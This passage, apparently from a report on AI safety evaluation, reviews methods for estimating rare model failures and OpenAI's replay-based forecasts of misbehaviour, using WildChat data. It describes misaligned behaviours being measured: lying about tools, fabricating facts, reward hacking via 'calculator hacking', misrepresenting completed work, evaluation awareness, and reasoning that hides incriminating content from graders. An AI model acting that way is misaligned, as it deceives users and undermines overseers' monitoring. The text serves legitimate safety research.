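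The estimate can be imprecise. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of conversations. For 10,000 conversations, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. The error would be much smaller in the bank example, where few types occur only once, but a count of five such types could easily have been two or nine.

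A more awkward problem is that the estimate depends on how the tester sorts failures into types. If the tester groups the five one-off failures as "wrong information", that type has occurred five times, no type has occurred exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero. If the tester instead separates failures by card, language and wording until all 40 are different, the estimate rises to 0.4%. The tester should therefore define the types before looking at the results, in as much detail as is useful for fixing the failures.

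The formula also assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so the 0.05% does not include failures that a new tool makes possible.

### Sampling where failures are likely

A tester who has some idea which types of cases cause failures can test those types more often than they occur in real use. In stratified sampling, the tester chooses how many cases of each type to test, then weights the results by how often each type occurs in real use.

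Suppose 1% of requests involve moving money. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 1,000 of them, and if none failed, the bound on their failure rate would be 0.3%. If the tester instead draws half the sample from money requests, and again none fail, the bound on their failure rate falls to 0.006%. But only 50,000 cases are left to cover the other 99% of use, so the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.003% to about 0.006%. This is worthwhile if failures with money are especially serious, or if the tester has other reasons to think the rest of the product is safe.

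Importance sampling extends this idea to individual cases. The tester samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration:

weight = probability of the case in reality / probability of the case in the altered distribution

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of samples. For example, suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and an altered copy gives it with probability 0.2. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the reply appears about 200 times, each with a weight of 0.0005. These weights total 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. In 1,000 samples from the original model, the reply would probably not appear at all.

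Suppose there is a second harmful reply, which the original gives with probability 0.0003 and the copy with probability one in a million. The true failure rate is 0.0004, but 1,000 samples from the copy will almost certainly miss the second reply, leaving the estimate near 0.0001. If the reply appears once, its weight of 300 raises the estimate to 0.3. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low and see nothing in the data to indicate the error.

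### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another approach forecasts rare failures from near misses. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query thousands of times and then answer it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query gets a bad answer its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each query in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

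Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then produce a bad answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, after a transformation that makes this pattern a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a pattern.

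The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with queries written by a language model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

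Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries and call this only slightly more extrapolation. That seems too confident to me as a general rule for developers, because a line fitted to ten points can hold over three orders of magnitude and still bend over the next three.

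### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem whose answers they could check. They fed random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) to three small models and compared methods of estimating how often each model's top prediction would be a particular token. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to be much use.

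One group of methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. A second approach recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This can turn 65,000 recordings into over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

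Wu and Hilton produced that ranking after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They made the adjustment because their scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without it. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate the probability.

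Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten events in a row. It was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did about as well as recombination or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate.

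Two other studies from 2026 keep the query fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a bad reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why one reply per query is too few. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's single most likely reply, they got a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, they got at least one harmful answer to 74%.

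To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance, sampled from the copy, and reweighted the results. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling. The match is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm estimates much below that. The same automated judge graded both sets of replies, so any harm it overlooked would be missing from both estimates.

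Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study even rarer events, down to one in a billion. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The training needs only a rough signal. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal might just reward delete commands.

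Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, 95% of estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of about 16. Each estimate took 128 samples after training. An error of that size is tolerable if we would otherwise know only that the rate is below one in 100,000. But they warn that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", which is the same problem as with the second harmful reply.

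### Conditions missing from the inputs

All of these methods start with a given query or source of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst risk among held-back queries with good results, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test set and the held-back set. The test set would therefore have contained other rewordings of nearly every held-back request.

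Even rewording a request can change the failure rate so much that an accurate estimate for one version is almost no guide to the other. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, another open model, would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million attempts. For one rewording of that request, they estimated 19%.

A condition that is absent from every input is a more serious problem. If no test conversation includes a tool like Nubank's for changing addresses, any failure that depends on the tool has a probability of exactly zero under the test distribution. A steeper extrapolation or a better altered copy would not reveal the failure, because both still estimate its probability under that distribution.

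Wu and Hilton suggest making the input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in deployment, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophe. This could reveal that a dangerous failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the tester chooses the probability of each case, which need not match its share of real use. The distribution may also omit cases the tester does not foresee. For example, a tester who does not expect the assistant to have an address-changing tool is unlikely to include one.

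## Replaying real conversations with a model before its release

A developer whose product is already in use can draw most of its test cases from the millions of conversations its users have had with it. The developer cuts a recorded conversation off just after one of the user's messages and has a candidate model write the next reply. The part before the cut is called a conversation prefix. If the prefixes are a fair sample of use, the share of bad replies forecasts how often the candidate will misbehave after release, and the developer can check the forecast against later traffic.

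OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Three of its researchers, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, described a forerunner in December 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, this earlier research could predict whether real rates would rise very significantly. The earlier research also reported two deceptive behaviors in GPT-5.1: asking for confirmation it didn't need, and a browser trick now known as calculator hacking. The June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues set out the full method and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

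### The method in five steps

Suppose that model Y is in use and the company is thinking of replacing it with model X.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
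4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare.

Williams and colleagues label such a simulation X → Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replied to messages people had sent to GPT-5.2.

The graders have to stay the same between steps 4 and 5, because otherwise a change in the graders could look like a change in the model. The drawback is that a failure the graders always miss will be absent from both the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast will look accurate.

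In this study the grader was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which judged only the last reply. For misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The "fabricated facts" category covers statements that the model presents as true but that its own reasoning contradicts. The grader can detect this mismatch only if it appears in the written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The same grader might therefore flag fewer lies even if the model is no more honest.

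### Predicting the direction of change

The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, one of which is a model remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so they forecast only the three later releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

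The first test was whether the simulation could predict which behaviours would become more common and which less common. The comparison with Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, giving 27 changes, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7 (the 54% mentioned earlier). On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much use for those.

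The simulation was right in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, and the gap comes from five cases. Two concern help with violent crime. The other three concern extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the scores were tied and each tie counted as a miss. The simulated rates of extremism moved in the right direction each time, but only by about 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000 replies, which is about one reply in a sample of 200,000, so there was probably some luck involved. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7, which is a much less impressive lead.

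In a forum post announcing the research, Williams and colleagues attributed the result of 12 out of 13, which they gave as "92%", to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes belong to that release. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. The other nine changes were already known when the researchers made their forecasts.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Forecasting the rate is harder. Williams and colleagues mostly judge these forecasts by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. The error is 1.5 if the forecast is 10 per 100,000 and the observed rate is 15, or the reverse. To avoid dividing by zero, they add half a case to every count and one to every sample size.

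Across the three releases and 20 categories, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account, reports a median error of 1.5 and worst errors that can be roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

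These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
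| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The behaviour roughly tripled, to about one reply in 480, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed the increase.

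In general, though, that assumption did about as well as the simulation. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds. Over the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation and GPT-5.2's old rates both have a correlation of about 0.87 with the observed figures and a median error of a factor of about 1.5. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 categories and the old rates for 13, but the old rates were never wrong by much more than a factor of five.

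### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues had anticipated this comparison. They preregistered three hypotheses, publicly recording them and the rules for judging them in advance. The first was that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and the second was that it would beat estimates from Challenging Prompts.

For these tests they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real data:

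score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of sampled replies, and K is the number of those replies that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. They averaged the difference in score between the two methods over all categories. They then calculated how often a difference at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if a coin toss decided which method got which score in each category.

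The final p-value for the first hypothesis was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. This result provides no support for the claim that the simulation does better than assuming no change.

The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation's results on two of them nearly cancelled out. It gained a lot over the old rates on lying about tools but lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the true rate. It also did worse on calculator hacking, but the old rates would have scored slightly better overall even without that behaviour.

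Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to the fact that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. By multiplicative error, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, but can see where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and the forecast was more accurate in 4 of them.

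The history of the second hypothesis is more complicated because both the forecasts and the baselines changed along the way.

| Version | Beats the previous model's rates? | Beats Challenging Prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, errors corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

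The researchers registered their first forecasts around the release of GPT-5.4. They say they did so before it, though the system card is dated 5 March; the discrepancy may only reflect time zones. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the two weeks of traffic used as the test but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The revised forecasts were therefore made after the release but without knowledge of the outcomes. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls them "pre-registered", which is correct but easy to misread as meaning registered before release.

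After looking at the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The final p = 0.047 for the second hypothesis therefore comes from an analysis the team changed after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmatory.

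The baseline in the second test was also fairly weak. To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a rate, the researchers fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to three earlier models for each category. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and for non-violent crime this gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 11.4. The simulation did better than this baseline in six of nine categories.

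Revising the forecasts did not always improve them. GPT-5.4's system card estimated before release that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the earlier estimate was closer if the grading was comparable.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times. An automated audit found nothing new, which supports the hypothesis if the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The researchers assumed this, and their evidence for it is one behaviour from an earlier release.

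### Calculator hacking

That behaviour was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums but behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, meaning the model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

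When OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, the audit flagged calculator hacking. OpenAI concludes that the audit would have caught the problem before release. This supports replay, because people who write test prompts can only test for failures they think of, and few would have thought of this one. But OpenAI also reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its charts, so it was an easy case. The audit might be much worse at detecting a behaviour that occurs ten times in 700,000 conversations.

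Calculator hacking also produced the method's worst forecast. It occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have wrongly concluded that the problem had almost gone away.

Chance can't explain an error that large. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three replies in 200,000, and the true rate would have produced about 70. Something in the simulation must have suppressed the behaviour.

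### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users write different things from the old model's users, or because the replay differs from the live product. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by running a further simulation, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two ratios:

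forecast ÷ observed = (5.4 → 5.2 ÷ 5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4 ÷ observed)

In the first ratio the model and the replay environment are the same, so any difference comes from the prefixes. In the second the prefixes come from the same period of use, so any difference comes from the environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If old prefixes halve the estimate and the environment triples it, the final forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.5.

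The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, GPT-5.4's worst error would have been about 2.5. Calculator hacking had a total error of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was mundane: they had drawn replies from the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. A harder problem is that tools depend on things outside the conversation, such as web pages or files, which may have changed since the user wrote. It makes sense that a behaviour involving the misuse of a browser tool would suffer from an unfaithful replay more than, say, a hateful joke. (OpenAI has tried using another model to imitate the tools' responses, with promising results.)

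The environment matters more than the prefixes, which helps the method because engineers can improve the environment but cannot obtain next month's conversations. This also lets the developer partly check the simulation before release, by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. If the simulated rates are far from the known ones, there is little reason to trust the simulation for the next model.

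The prefixes were also a source of error, though. In the earlier releases, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. This was true of the median category, but the largest shifts happened between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions rather than from users. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. A short window can miss seasonal requests, however.

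### Conversations outside the sample

The exclusions listed earlier, such as Temporary Chats and file attachments, remove much of what people do with OpenAI's models. The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, and included the coding tool Codex only in a separate experiment on work inside OpenAI.

The validation can't show how much these exclusions matter, because the observed rates came from traffic filtered in the same way. If people in Temporary Chats ask for disallowed content twice as often as everyone else, the forecast and the observed rate will both be too low for ChatGPT as a whole, but the exclusion won't create any gap between them. An error of 1.5 therefore applies only to the filtered traffic, since the excluded conversations have neither a forecast nor a measured outcome.

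Some of the missing groups probably differ from the others. People presumably choose a Temporary Chat when they don't want to leave a record, and a company that builds the model into its own software may give it instructions and tools that no ChatGPT user has. The study doesn't show whether its forecasts would be too high or too low for these groups.

The remaining conversations also differ slightly from what users wrote, because OpenAI automatically removes identifying details first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that this removal may cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and may affect one model more than another.

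Replays also miss rare failures because they use a finite sample of conversations. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### One reply at a time

In each replay the candidate writes only one reply. The earlier replies in the prefix came from the old model, and the user's messages respond to those replies, so the replay tests the candidate on a conversation it might not have got into. Suppose GPT-5.2 gave a customer a long list of possible faults with a washing machine, and the customer wrote back "tried all that". GPT-5.4 might have started by asking which machine it was, and then the customer would not have written that message.

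Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The 5.4 → 5.4 comparison, which uses prefixes from GPT-5.4's real conversations, is also somewhat reassuring, since those conversations already include any changes in how users behaved in response to the model. Switching from the old prefixes to these changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

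But that comparison covers only the second and third weeks after release. People may gradually learn that they can trust a new model with their accounts, or confide in it more each month, and a failure that depends on such slow changes won't be visible in the first three weeks. A count of bad replies also doesn't show whether they are spread thinly over all users or concentrated on a few people who talk to the model every night. For emotional reliance, one of the 20 categories, that distribution matters more than the total.

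Replay is weakest where the new model can do something the old one could not, because a new tool could be available throughout the simulation but rarely come up. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances".

### Forecasts for later models

Four releases by one company are a short record, and the 60 forecasts are not independent. Forecasts for the same release share users, graders and software, so a single fault can spoil many of them at once. The evidence is closer to three independent tests than to 60, and only one of the three was blind.

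Later releases could have extended the record. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but called the system "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, says that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and GPT-5.5's real rates. The improvements may well have been worth making, but each major change to the method makes its earlier record less relevant. Running the old version alongside the new one would have preserved the comparison.

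The GPT-5.6 forecasts use a more cautious design. OpenAI replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, and compared the two simulations. If the environment halves the rate of some behaviour for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI tested changes for significance at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of tests. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would be expected to appear significant by chance.

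Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation nearly missed it in GPT-5.4. Replaying GPT-5.4 with the improved software would directly test whether its calculator hacking now appears at close to the real rate.

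By September, the replay in the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card used coding work from inside OpenAI. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and its predecessor 73 times. OpenAI describes this as an additional signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

The accuracy a developer needs depends on the decision. OpenAI used the first GPT-5.4 forecasts mainly to look for worrying increases, and for that purpose an error of a factor of 1.5 hardly matters. But the revised forecasts would have been poor at detecting large increases. The rates of seven of the 20 behaviours rose by a factor of about 1.5 or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecast was at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's observed rate for only one of the seven, lying about tools, and was below that rate for three. Comparing two simulations, as OpenAI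 did for GPT-5.6, would also have flagged hate, whose simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000.

If the next ChatGPT model has much the same users and tools, most forecasts of common misbehaviour will probably be within a factor of two or three of the actual rate, with an occasional large error. There is much less evidence about how accurate forecasts would be for another company's product, since its replay software would have faults of its own. Outside researchers can try a similar method with public conversations, which gave less accurate but still informative forecasts for OpenAI's models.

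Another company could learn a lot without waiting for a release, just by replaying its current model on last week's conversations and checking whether known misbehaviour recurs at the rate seen in real use. To find out how much users change their behaviour when the model changes, it would have to release a new model and repeat the comparison.

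## Public conversation records, and the people and uses they leave out

OpenAI can replay last month's ChatGPT conversations because it holds the logs. Regulators, academics and rival companies don't have them, and users' privacy is a good reason not to share them. An outsider who wants to forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use therefore needs conversations that people have agreed to make public. Such collections exist, but the people who agree may be very different from a company's usual customers and may make very different requests.

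### The WildChat collection

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models. They put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where people host AI demonstrations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on collecting and sharing their conversations, and then confirm their choice, before they could type anything.

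The first full release covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, though the GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 because of its cost. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details, set aside 14,743 conversations for a separate benchmark, and published the other 1,039,785. These came from 204,736 internet addresses, the closest available measure of the number of users.

WildChat is more international than the other public collections of real conversations. English makes up 53% of its exchanges, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size, and 92% in ShareGPT. Another 13% are in Chinese and 12% in Russian. But its uses are lopsided. In a sample that Zhao and colleagues classified by the first message in English, 61.9% of the conversations were requests for help with writing and only 6.7% were about coding.

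### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll, two of the researchers behind OpenAI's replay method, tested whether outsiders could use it with WildChat (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). They randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to every one. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

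The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts like these can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they are not much use for telling whether a rate has doubled.

As with the forecasts from private logs, lasting differences between categories may account for much of this correlation. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00002). Two rankings of five models that differ only in swapping the first and third have a correlation of 0.6. For three of the models, the earlier study by Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were right about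 which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat can also reveal faults that only a newer model has. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay at about the same rate as in real use, even though people wrote the messages more than a year before the model existed.

#### Categories tied to agents

WildChat did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). These are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. Raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others.

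The figure of 37 could come from a few very inaccurate forecasts, and doesn't mean that a typical forecast in these categories was that far off. Sheahan and Carroll also report that the average error over all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, was a factor of 3.6. No error can be smaller than 1, so the six could not have averaged more than about 4.5 on that scale. Sheahan and Carroll don't define "raw", but they presumably mean ratios without the usual adjustment for very small counts, which become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. A second measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly larger errors in these categories, so the weakness is real even if 37 exaggerates it.

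The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be an even poorer guide to a coding agent.

#### Two sets of error figures

OpenAI published different error figures for WildChat in the paper and in the blog post. Williams and colleagues report an average multiplicative error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Their figures cover three models, whereas Sheahan and Carroll's cover five, and a footnote in the post gives this as the reason for the differences. The gap is clearest for misaligned behaviour:

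| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | the same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error when the grader reads the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error when it does not | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If nothing else changed, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged a little over 5 to raise the overall figures this much. These are the two oldest models in the test, so the age of the conversations cannot fully explain WildChat's errors.

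The post also says that WildChat's errors were 1.86 times those of private data, while the paper's figures give a ratio of only 1.4. The post makes a different comparison from the paper, between WildChat and a replay of each model's own conversations, which nobody could run before release.

The second row of errors matters most to outsiders because companies usually keep a model's raw reasoning private. The increase in error from 2.5 to 3.1 was not statistically significant, but it was uneven. In the larger test, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the grader could not read the reasoning. This makes sense because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

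For an outsider, a forecast within a factor of three is often a big improvement on having none. OpenAI can use the previous model's real rates, which predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as its own simulation did, but most outsiders don't have that data. They also can't check their forecasts unless the company publishes the actual rates. So far, forecasts have been checked only for OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies, since its conversations came from people talking to OpenAI's models.

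### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight.

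Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models, which is what one would see if a single model were two places out of position. (The Petri scores came from a published chart on which some points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from their release dates.)

Surprisingly, short, mostly harmless conversations give nearly the same order as elaborate tests for dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but are uncertain which is right. WildChat may be picking up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing badly, in which case the agreement is no evidence that WildChat measures high-stakes behaviour.

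I think a third explanation deserves as much weight. Both sets of scores showed a similar trend over time. If newer models tend to do better on almost any test of conduct, two tests will rank old and new models in much the same order even when they measure different things. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help separate these explanations, but eleven models are too few for this.

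The choice of judge could also bias the ranking, since an OpenAI model might favour replies from other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out a bias the two judges share.

### Who appears in usage records

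WildChat records each user's approximate location, browser and language settings, but not their age, education, income or occupation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that people may have chosen a free, anonymous chatbot over ChatGPT itself because they had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content.

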